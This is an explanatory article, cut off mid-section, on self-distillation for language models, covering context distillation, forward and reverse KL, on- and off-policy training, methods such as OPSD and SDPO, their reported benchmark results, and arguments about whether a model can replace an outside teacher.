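# Training a Language Model on Its Own Prompted Reasoning, and Whether This Can Replace an Outside Teacher

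## How a model is trained on its own prompted answers

Self-distillation is a method of training a language model on its own behaviour under a better prompt. Language models often reason more accurately, or behave more carefully, when the prompt includes extra text such as an instruction to work step by step, a worked solution or a set of principles. The improvement lasts only while the extra text is in the prompt. Self-distillation trains the model to keep the improvement without that text. The model with the extra text in its prompt serves as the teacher, and the same model without it is the student.

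*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the technique as "context distillation" and used it to make a raw text predictor behave like a polite assistant. Companies now use methods derived from it. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used a form of self-distillation to train its Composer 2.5 coding model.

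Most ways of improving a model need something from outside it: a stronger model to copy, people to write or judge answers, or problems whose answers a program can check. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to copy, and expert labour is expensive. A model that learned from its own prompted answers might need less of all three, though researchers disagree about how much less.

### Prompts and probabilities

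A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

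The model conditions on the prompt at every step, so changing the prompt changes the probability distribution for every token that follows, without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

Self-distillation can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to judge whether statements broke safety standards. The model got 30.7% of the test items right without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's text) and 69.5% with one that other researchers had optimised for such tasks. After self-distillation, it got about 83% with no system prompt. The trained model may have outperformed its prompted version because training also gave it practice on many similar inputs, which is how Ye and colleagues explain a similar result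 in their experiments on mathematics and games.

### Four sources of supervision

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general text. It needs a signal about which outputs to make more likely, and this signal can come from four main sources.

People can supply the training signal as human labels, by writing example answers or choosing the better of two answers. A verifier, such as an answer key or a suite of software tests, can mark finished attempts right or wrong, and training then raises the probability of the attempts that pass. An external teacher, usually a stronger or more specialised model, can supply answers or token probabilities for the student to match. This is distillation in its ordinary sense, and Lambert names Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models whose developers used recent forms of it. The last source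 is the self-teacher, which is the student model itself, or a frozen copy, with extra text in its prompt. The two have the same weights when training starts, so the self-teacher's advantage comes from the extra text.

A verifier gives one verdict on an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. A teacher, whether a separate model or the model itself, can give far more detailed guidance by providing a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at every token. But when the model is its own teacher, that guidance comes from the same weights that need improving, whereas the correctness of an answer key does not depend on the model.

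Developers can also mix the sources. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026), models solved mathematics problems with an extra instruction in the prompt. The student, which was not given the instruction, received only the solutions that a verifier marked correct.

### The recipe

Suppose the input is "What is the sum of the first 20 odd numbers?" and the model, without extra prompting, tends to start adding and lose track partway through. The developer takes four steps.

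1. Choose the extra text. Here it might be "Try small cases and look for a pattern before you calculate."
2. Put it in the prompt and obtain the model's response. With the instruction there, the model works out that the first sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, recognises the squares, and answers 400. The developer can save the text of this response, or the probabilities at each token, or both.
3. Remove the extra text, leaving the bare question.
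4. Train the model so that, given the bare question, its probabilities move towards those it had with the instruction in place.

The developer repeats this over thousands of questions. If the training works, the model learns to look for patterns in small cases without the instruction, including on questions outside the training set.

### Measuring the gap

Step 4 needs a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write q(a) for the teacher's probability of token a and p(a) for the student's. There are two versions, because the measure is not symmetrical:

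Forward KL: D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)]

Reverse KL: D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. They are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, they are measured in nats.

Take one position in the answer, just after the words "Let us look for a", and suppose only three tokens are possible.

| Next token | Teacher q | Student p | Contribution to forward KL | Gradient on the student's logit |
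|---|---|---|---|---|
| pattern | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.593 | −0.4 |
| formula | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.183 | +0.3 |
| shortcut | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 | +0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.34 nats | 0 |

The last column shows the gradient, which is the rate at which the forward KL rises as each token's logit rises. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For forward KL, the gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction, so the logit for "pattern" goes up and the other two go down. If one could apply a step of size 1 to these three logits alone, the student's distribution would become roughly (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) and the divergence would fall from 0.34 to 0.13. Real training changes the weights that produce the logits, and all positions in all texts share those weights, so training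 at one position can change the model's predictions at another.

A developer who has saved only the teacher's text, without its probabilities, can still do something close to this. Ordinary fine-tuning treats the token the teacher wrote as the only right answer. That token is usually "pattern", but one time in five it is "formula", and then the gradient is (0.3, −0.5, 0.2), which pushes the student further towards the token it already overuses. Over many samples from the teacher, the gradients average to (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). Training on sampled text therefore has the same objective as forward KL, but its gradients are noisier.

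Reverse KL in this example is also about 0.34 nats, and its gradient, (−0.36, 0.29, 0.07), is close to that of forward KL. The gradients differ much more when the student gives very little probability to the teacher's most likely token. If the student's probabilities are (0.01, 0.79, 0.20) and the teacher's are unchanged, the gradient on the logit for "pattern" is −0.69 under forward KL but only about −0.05 under reverse KL. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability of writing it, so it is good at suppressing the student's present mistakes but slow to introduce a move that the student hardly ever makes.

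Forward KL, by contrast, can make a student spread its probability too widely when it cannot match the teacher exactly, because it heavily penalises the student for leaving out anything the teacher might write. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks and a student that can form only one. The student covers both peaks under forward KL and puts much of its probability between them, whereas under reverse KL it concentrates on one peak. A self-taught student has the same network as its teacher, so size is not an obstacle, but it may still fail to match the teacher because the teacher's prompt contains information that the student lacks.

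### Whose answers the student trains on

The choice of divergence leaves open which text the two distributions are compared on. In off-policy training the teacher writes it:

1. Take an input x and the extra text c.
2. Let a frozen copy of the model write an answer y with both c and x in its prompt.
3. Delete c.
4. At each token of y, compare the teacher's distribution, given c, x and the earlier tokens of y, with the student's, given only x and the earlier tokens.
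5. Change the student's weights to reduce the average forward KL over the tokens of y.
6. Go on to the next stored answer.

In on-policy training the student writes it:

1. Take an input x and the extra text c.
2. Let the student, as it now is, write an answer y from x alone.
3. Run the self-teacher over c, x and y. It writes nothing of its own; it only gives its distribution at each token the student wrote.
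4. Change the student's weights to reduce the average divergence, often reverse KL, over the tokens of y.
5. Throw y away, and let the updated student write fresh answers for the next batch.

The case for the second version is that a student trained only on its teacher's answers never practises recovering from its own errors. In use, it will produce partial answers that the teacher would seldom have written. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains that off-policy training does not prepare the student for these. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. A result from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn by copying an expert, suggests how large it can be. If a learner errs at a rate ε per step along the expert's own paths, its total error over T steps can grow as fast as εT², because one slip leads into unfamiliar situations where it is likely to slip again. When the expert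 corrects the learner along the learner's own paths, the growth can fall to εT. Making an answer ten times as long then raises the bound tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models and not as a guarantee, since the proof counts only whether each action matches the expert's, while distillation compares whole distributions.

In on-policy training, the teacher has to give feedback on text it would not have written, and that feedback may be poor. Song and Zheng cite work on mathematical reasoning in which a fixed teacher became less accurate at finishing solutions as the part written by the student grew longer. On-policy training also takes more compute, because the student must keep generating new answers.

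*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) follows the common practice of pairing forward KL with off-policy training and reverse KL with on-policy training. Song and Zheng point out that the direction of KL and who writes the training text are separate choices. In one of the self-distillation methods they compare, the student writes the text but is still matched to the teacher by forward KL. The main comparison by Ye and colleagues changes both at once, using reverse KL for their on-policy method and forward KL for the off-policy baseline, so it cannot show which change made the difference.

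A vocabulary holds many thousands of tokens, so developers often sum over only some of them. In their mathematics and game experiments, Ye and colleagues kept only the 256 tokens to which the student gave the highest probabilities. Lambert describes a version that needs less computation because it scores only the token the student wrote. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. In the example above, "pattern" scores +0.85 and "formula" scores −0.92.

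Results also depend on whether the self-teacher stays fixed. Ye and colleagues tested both options on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 9.4% untrained. The model reached 53.9% when its teacher was a frozen copy of itself, but only 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's. Runs with a changing teacher also sometimes failed completely after a number of steps. A common compromise is to use a slowly moving average of the student's past weights as the teacher.

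### What goes into the prompt, and what the student keeps

The extra text comes in two kinds, which place very different demands on the student. A scaffolding prompt is a fixed instruction or set of principles, the same for every input. Dilkes and colleagues used five such prompts, one of which told the model to identify a problem's symmetry and consider how it could reduce the number of cases. Such advice may be useless on a given problem. Privileged context is text about one input: its verified solution, an expert's demonstration, or the error message from a failed program. Dilkes and colleagues note that this text is sure to help with its own problem because of how it is constructed, but somebody or something has to produce it for every problem.

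The student may be able to absorb a scaffolding prompt completely, because the text never varies and its effect is a general habit. It cannot absorb privileged context, such as a solution, in the same way, because the prompt contains no solution when the model is in use and the student can recover one only by solving the problem. From a teacher that has the solution, the student can learn only what carries over from one problem to the next, such as which kinds of step tend to lead towards a solution. Methods that show the self-teacher a verified solution while the student writes the text depend on there being enough of this transferable knowledge.

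Either kind of text can involve outside help, even when the teacher and student share weights. Dilkes and colleagues chose their five instructions from candidates proposed by Anthropic's Claude models, which are much stronger than the small Qwen3 models being trained.

A developer must also decide how much of the teacher's response to keep. Models usually do better on hard problems when they write a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps, before the final answer. If the developer keeps the trace in the training text, the student learns to write these steps without being told to. If the developer trains on the final answer alone, as *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) did with addition, the student has to reach the answer without writing the steps. Success at one is no evidence of success at the other, because keeping the trace changes the model's habits, while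 removing it requires the model to do the same work with much less computation.

### The first experiment

Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", and were not trying to improve reasoning. They began with the simplest method available, a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before any of the tests existed.

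The prompt worked, but it took up space in the model's limited context window and used computation at every reply. Fine-tuning the model on the fourteen conversations would avoid this, but it has a different effect. Fine-tuning on a text makes the model predict more text of that sort, while a prompt makes it predict what would come after the prompt. Askell and colleagues showed this with a counting example. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next with near certainty. A model fine-tuned on that list does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it soon continues the count once a sequence is under way.

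To keep the second effect they trained the model with the loss

L(θ) = D( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the fixed prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model under training. This is the forward KL defined above, with the prompted original as teacher.

Half of the text X was general training data and half came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, so neither teacher nor student wrote it. The researchers ran their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, over this text with the prompt in front. They stored its fifty highest probabilities at each token and pooled the rest into one extra category. They then trained models of every size in their series, from 13 million parameters upwards, to match the stored values without the prompt. Only the largest model was learning from itself, while the smaller ones were learning from a bigger model,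 so their results partly reflect ordinary distillation.

The team wrote about two hundred pairs of responses, sorted into helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous group, and measured how often a model favoured the better response in each pair. The prompt raised scores, more so in larger models, and distillation preserved much of the gain. Harmlessness scores rose too, although none of the fourteen conversations in the prompt showed an assistant refusing a harmful request. This is some evidence that the models had learned a general character and not just the specific behaviour in those conversations, but the test was small and was run by the same team that built the models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, distillation slightly improved the largest models' results.

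They also had the models continue a thousand sentence openings, half of them labelled toxic, and scored the results with an automatic detector. Prompting and distillation both lowered toxicity, and by similar amounts in the large models. The comparison between prompting and distillation is more reliable than the comparison with the untreated model, because the prompted and distilled models received each opening inside the same request for a non-toxic completion, while the untreated model received it without that request.

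On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, prompting and distillation both lowered accuracy slightly. Hired workers who chatted with prompted and distilled versions of the two largest models preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation lost something. Distillation beat fine-tuning on the conversations themselves, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers put two short conversations back into the prompt at test time.

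So a model could be trained to keep most of the effect of a fixed prompt about manners. Askell and colleagues suspected the approach would be limited, because a prompt might only get a model to imitate a blend of what was in its training data, and never to exceed the performance found there.

Later work takes three views of that doubt. The first is that a model can be its own teacher, because a good prompt draws out ability the model already has and training can make it use that ability by default. The second is that a model still needs an outside teacher, because no prompt can draw out knowledge or skill it lacks. The third is that supervision has moved into the prompt, where solutions, feedback and principles from people, stronger models and verifiers replace labels.

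## The case that a model can be its own teacher

Following a solution to a hard problem is usually easier than finding one. It takes a long search to find by hand the two primes that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check in a minute that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Researchers who think a model can teach itself start from this difference. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, cite earlier evidence that language models are often better at evaluating answers than at producing them. They hypothesise that explaining a correct answer, which they call rationalisation, is also easier than producing one.

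A model that cannot solve a problem may still be able to judge its own attempt once the solution is in its prompt. Suppose the student is factoring 8,633 and has tried a few small primes without success. It gives a high probability to trying more primes, although 8,633 is 93² − 4², which factors at once into 89 × 97. The self-teacher is the same model with a solution in its prompt that uses the difference of squares, so it gives more probability to the words that begin that approach. Training the student to reduce the gap between the two distributions makes it more likely to choose the better method at that point. At most other tokens, the solution makes little difference to the probabilities, so the student hardly changes.

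The usual alternative, for problems with checkable answers, is reinforcement learning, here meaning the training on a verifier's marks described in the previous section. The standard algorithm in these experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of attempts at each problem, gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

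Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in a correct attempt gets +1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. Sensible steps in a failed attempt get the same penalty as the mistake that ruined it. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A self-teacher gives guidance on each token whether or not any attempt succeeds.

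An external teacher has the same advantage, but it also has its own phrasing and preferred methods, and some of its guidance may only push the student towards those. A self-teacher should differ from the student only in the information it has, and it is no larger, which limits the compute needed to run it.

### Showing the teacher a verified solution

Zhao and colleagues' method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), needs a set of problems with verified solutions. In their illustration, the student's prompt asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt adds a reference solution, which finds the derivative 6x + 2 and the value 14, followed by an instruction to understand that solution and solve the problem "using your own approach". The student's attempt comes next, as if the teacher were writing it. The instruction is meant to make it natural for a second solution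 to follow the first.

Write x for the problem, s for its verified solution and y for the student's attempt, which has N tokens. The loss for one attempt is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ D( q(· | x, s, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) )

where q is the teacher and p_θ the student. The method allows several divergences, but the main version uses forward KL with a cap on large terms, as *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out. The teacher keeps the weights the model had at the start, which Zhao and colleagues found made training more stable and kept the student from drifting too far.

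The teacher never writes out an explanation, so whatever understanding it has of the solution shows up only in its probabilities. This distinguishes OPSD from STaR, an older method in which a model writes explanations and trains only on those that reach the right answer. Unlike STaR, OPSD doesn't check whether the attempts it trains on succeed. Checking would be hard because OPSD stops the student after 1,024 tokens, often before it gives a final answer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the early tokens matter most because they determine which approach the solution takes.

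Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that the teacher and student differ in style as well as in what they know. The experiments used Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that makes the model write a long reasoning trace before it answers. The researchers turned this mode off for the student and on in the teacher's prompt, because this combination produced the largest divergence on mathematical words. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model had an average divergence of 0.79 on words of style, such as "wait", "so" and "maybe", and only 0.06 on mathematical words, such as "factor" and "equation", which means that much of the training signal concerned style.

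To stop these words from dominating, Zhao and colleagues capped the amount that any one vocabulary entry could add to the KL. In their tests on the 1.7B model, this stabilised training and prevented a collapse in accuracy. But the cap can also push logits in the wrong direction, as it does in the example from the previous section. The teacher's preferred token there, "pattern", added 0.593 to the forward KL. A cap of 0.05, the default in the code released with *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, replaces this with a constant, which has no gradient, so only the terms for "formula" and "shortcut" still affect training. The gradients on the three logits change from (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.09, −0.05, −0.04), so training now lowers "pattern" and raises the other two.

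Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Clipping Reverses Correction* that the capped loss can push the student away from its teacher in this way. When they compared training runs that differed only in the cap, the capped runs produced substantially more responses that started repeating and kept repeating to the end. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a cap of 0.05 removed at least 94% of the positive part of the KL. OPSD's published scores come from training with a cap, so they may understate what the method could achieve, or may be partly due to an effect other than matching the teacher.

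Zhao and colleagues tested the models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Each model attempted every problem twelve times with thinking mode on. The figures below are percentage accuracies averaged over the three contests.

| Model | Untrained | OPSD after 100 steps | OPSD, best checkpoint for each contest |
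|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

With the 8B model, GRPO reached 64.0% accuracy at its best, and supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions lowered accuracy to 59.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the solutions' brevity, which they say taught the model to write less when tested. OPSD used the same solutions without making the student copy them.

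The scores in the last column of the table are inflated because they come from the best of several saved versions of the model, chosen using the test results themselves. OPSD's lead of 0.8 points over GRPO is also smaller than the value of a single problem, since the three contests have only ninety problems in total. The evidence supports a tie on accuracy. The better argument for OPSD is that it needs less compute. It used one attempt per problem, of at most 1,024 tokens, where GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000. Within 100 steps of the 1.7B experiment, more than half of GRPO's batches had no variation in reward, so the model learned nothing from them. OPSD reached its best results on that model in about fifteen minutes on four H100 processors. Training much longer was risky because accuracy could collapse after 100 steps.

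### Showing the teacher what went wrong

A developer may have no worked solutions but still have a program that reports why an attempt failed. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, put such reports in the teacher's prompt. They call the method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. (Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations as the privileged context instead.)

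The student makes several attempts at a problem, and the software tests them. The teacher's prompt then contains the question, any error output from the failed attempt, and a correct solution if another attempt succeeded. Given this prompt, the teacher scores each token of the original attempt by the difference in log-probabilities described in the previous section.

This score replaces GRPO's advantage. A positive score means the feedback made the token look better, and a negative score means it made the token look worse. In one demonstration, Qwen3-8B was asked to write a function returning the numbers from 1 to n, and it correctly used a range ending at n + 1. It was then given the feedback "Don't include n." but no corrected program. With this feedback, the model's probabilities fell at the part of the code that set the end of the range and stayed much the same elsewhere.

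The basic loss is the reverse KL from student to teacher. To make training steadier, Hübotter and colleagues replaced it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL from each distribution to the mixture of the two. They also updated the teacher's weights slowly toward the student's. Training with a teacher that changed in step with the student reached 36.1% on their programming test before breaking down, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher and 49.3% for a slow-moving one. In Ye and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, described above, a frozen teacher also worked better than one that changed with the student.

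The programming benchmark was LiveCodeBench v6, which has 131 contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Feedback during training came from a random half of the tests used for the final score. Both methods trained under the same conditions, so the comparison with GRPO is fair, but the scores measure how well a model learns a set of problems more than how well it would handle new ones.

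Part of the improvement came from the extra information and part from having guidance at every token. Hübotter and colleagues separated the two by averaging the teacher's scores over each attempt, so that every token in an attempt got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, though by less than the full method did.

Hübotter and colleagues also tried SDPO without error messages, on science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. The teacher saw only a successful attempt by the same student. Across five tasks and two models, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. In chemistry, Olmo3-7B-Instruct, an open model from another developer, reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. In biology, however, GRPO was about three points better with both models. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In the example they print, GRPO's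 answer repeats one calculation four times and contains the word "Wait" 25 times.

In their experiments, the student outperformed its initial teacher, so the model's prompted performance before training did not limit what it could learn. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved 42.5% of the programming problems when its prompt included the error output and, where available, one of its own correct solutions. After 60 steps of training, the student solved 48.3% without either.

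The other result concerns nine very hard programming problems. For any one of them, Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts. Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO on each problem separately, updating the model after every batch of sixteen attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, this found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in a long conversation. Only SDPO solved one of the problems, which took it 321 attempts. At the start, the self-teacher could almost never solve such problems even with the feedback from one attempt, yet its token-by-token judgements were good enough to lead the student to solutions. This is the best evidence that a model can give useful guidance on problems it cannot solve. However, the sample is very small and includes only problems that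 at least one of the three methods eventually solved.

### Absorbing experience and instructions

In OPSD and SDPO, the teacher has information about the specific problem being solved. Ye and colleagues show that a model can also learn from general advice it has written for itself. In their method, On-Policy Context Distillation, the model first solves about thirty problems. After each one, it writes a general lesson from its own solution, without knowing whether that solution was right. One lesson from the mathematics problems was that modular arithmetic often reveals a repeating cycle, which shortens the calculation. The lessons are joined into one long list that serves as a scaffolding prompt, and the student trains to match a frozen copy of the model that is given this prompt.

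Ye and colleagues tried this on mathematics and on two text-based games, Sokoban and Frozen Lake. In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole. They removed some of the games' rules from the description, so the model had to work them out by playing. They also used the method to make a model absorb a medical system prompt that other researchers had optimised. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the teacher and student are the same size in every case.

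| Task | Model | Untrained | Extra text in prompt | Off-policy training | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Frozen Lake | Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
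| Medical questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

In every row, the student did better without the text than the original model did with it. But for mathematics and the games, Ye and colleagues saved the model every two steps and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which raises the trained scores somewhat. Some of the differences between on-policy and off-policy training are also small. On Frozen Lake, the on-policy score varied by 6.4 points either way, which is more than its lead over the off-policy score. For Sokoban, they used the list of lessons that had worked best on separate validation games, so that result reflects a good list, and a typical one might help less.

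Writing the lessons was necessary. When Ye and colleagues put the model's old solutions into the prompt unedited, accuracy on mathematics validation problems fell from 75.1% to 70.5%. When they used the lessons instead, accuracy rose to 77.4%.

### Model size

If self-teaching depends on understanding a solution or an error message, weak models should be bad at it, and SDPO's results fit this expectation. SDPO clearly beat GRPO with the larger Qwen3 models but only slightly with the smaller ones, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and weaker model. With Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the series, mixing SDPO's advantage estimates with a large share of GRPO's worked much better than SDPO alone. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to find its own mistakes in hindsight emerges as models grow.

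Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found the same weakness in models that book travel and handle customer requests. They gave the teacher a record of the actions a stronger model had taken on the same task, but models below the frontier often could not use it well. They therefore trained the model in both roles at once, so that it learned to use the record in its prompt while also learning to act on what it had gained when the record was absent.

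The evidence from OPSD is less consistent. In the first version, from January 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported that the benefit grew with model size and took this as support for their hypothesis. They later fixed two bugs, one of them in the prompt template, and reran the experiments. The results improved most for the smallest model, and in the table above the 1.7B model gains the most. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* found that the gain shrank with model size, from 3.05 points at 1.7B to 1.98 at 4B and 0.14 at 8B.

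With thinking mode off in both training and testing, the order reverses again, and the larger model gains more. According to the results published with the code for *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the 8B model's average on the three contests rose from 19.0% to 34.3% in 50 steps, then fell to 27.0% by step 100. The 1.7B model rose only from 8.7% to 9.0% in the first 50 steps. One explanation is that the gain depends on both whether the model can use the solution and how much ability it has that it is not already using. The 8B model scores 61.8% with thinking mode on, so it has a great deal of unused ability when the mode is off. It may have little left when the mode is on.

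### Composer 2.5

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the problem that self-distillation was meant to solve in the company's coding model. A coding agent may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in one task and get a single reward at the end. If the agent tries to call a tool that does not exist, gets an error, and then completes the task with hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the reward.

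Cursor's engineers dealt with this by inserting a short hint at the turn where the mistake occurred. For the missing tool, the hint is a reminder that lists the available tools. With the hint, the model gives less probability to the wrong tool and more to a valid one. A KL loss then moves the unhinted model towards those probabilities for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole task. Cursor applied the method to several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and how the model communicates with users.

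The account shows that the method is practical in a large training run, but does not measure what it contributed. Composer 2.5 and its predecessor both started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, but besides using the method, Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks and in more complex environments. Any of these changes could explain its improvement. Cursor's approach is also unusual. Composer 2.5 is the only production model in Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) whose teacher was the same model with a hint. Most of the others learned from separate teachers, often copies of the same base model that had specialised in one subject.

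### What the view predicts

Experiments can test this view. If the self-teacher's advantage comes from understanding the solution, taking away the solution or replacing it with a wrong one should remove most of the benefit. An early result goes against this. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* describes a variant that uses no correct answers. On five mathematics benchmarks with thinking mode off, it beat OPSD by 3.2 points with a 4B model and 2.3 points with an 8B model. This suggests that models may not need outside labels, but it also casts doubt on Zhao and colleagues' explanation of why self-teaching works.

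Self-distillation should also help most with problems slightly too hard for the student and fail on much harder ones because, as Zhao and colleagues accept, a model cannot teach itself from a solution it does not understand. On the slightly harder problems, a larger teacher should add little, because the solution in the prompt already gives the model enough information to teach itself. If larger teachers still consistently produce better students on these problems, the self-teacher must lack something that a solution cannot supply.

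What the student learns should carry over to unfamiliar problems, including ones that need long reasoning. SDPO's shorter answers are an improvement only if the omitted steps were unnecessary. If a student copies the confidence of a teacher that has seen the answer, the student might drop checks it still needs.

Finally, the student should keep improving past the level of its first teacher, because a teacher that shares the student's weights improves with it and can guide the next round. SDPO's students did surpass their original teacher, but over fewer than a hundred training steps and with new test results throughout. For the view to hold, this must continue over much longer runs and in models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

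## The case that an outside teacher is still needed

One reason to expect a self-taught model to stop improving is that the self-teacher's only advantage is the extra text in its prompt. Training can pass on only the difference this text makes.

### The ceiling argument

If the text in the prompt doesn't change the model's distribution at any token, the KL divergence is zero and the student learns nothing however long it trains. For example, an instruction to check the arithmetic may do nothing for a model that already checks it.

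Suppose the text raises a model's accuracy from 40% to 55%. The loss is lowest when the student behaves without the text exactly as the model behaves with it. Training therefore pushes the student toward 55% accuracy but no higher.

The developer can repeat the process with the trained student as the next teacher. If that student scores 55% without the text and 58% with it, the target for the second round is 58%. If it scores 55% either way, the student has nothing more to learn from the text. Repetition helps only if each new student makes a better teacher when prompted. This gets harder because training a student to act as though the text were there tends to use up the text's effect. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026), a study of financial reasoning, lists this as a limitation of self-distillation. Replacing the frozen teacher with the latest student after each pass through the data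 raises the limit on the gains but does not remove it, because they still depend on what a hint can draw out of the model's earlier training.

The argument is about what training aims at, and it doesn't set a strict limit on test scores. Ye and colleagues' student models did better than their prompted teachers, perhaps because of the extra practice, but it is less clear that such gains can continue over repeated rounds.

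When the extra text is a worked solution, the most that training can gain depends on how much the solution improves on what the model can already do. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) measured this on 800 problems like those used in training. With thinking mode on, the model solved 89.6% of them unaided, and a full worked solution in the prompt could add only about two points. None of the training methods in the study produced any of that gain. The solutions helped a great deal on the hardest problems, so the model could use them, but training did not teach it to do as well without them.

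A developer could instead show the teacher only the student's own successful attempts. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that the student then learns nothing from a problem it never solves. A student with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only about an 8% chance of solving it in eight attempts. Expert-written solutions can cover such problems, but a fixed set of them does not change as the student improves, and *Self-Evolution Reasoner* argues that this also limits how far the student can improve.

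### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) put the argument mathematically in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, starting from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that training a model on its own outputs cannot give it new information. Such training can still make the model's existing knowledge easier to reach, because a model that already recognises good answers can learn to write them more often.

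They define a self-reward as a score that depends only on the original model, with no outside feedback, and sharpening as any process that moves probability towards answers with a high self-reward. Their theorems use the simplest such score, the log-probability that the original model π gives to the whole answer:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

Let y*(x) be the answer with the highest score for prompt x. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts.

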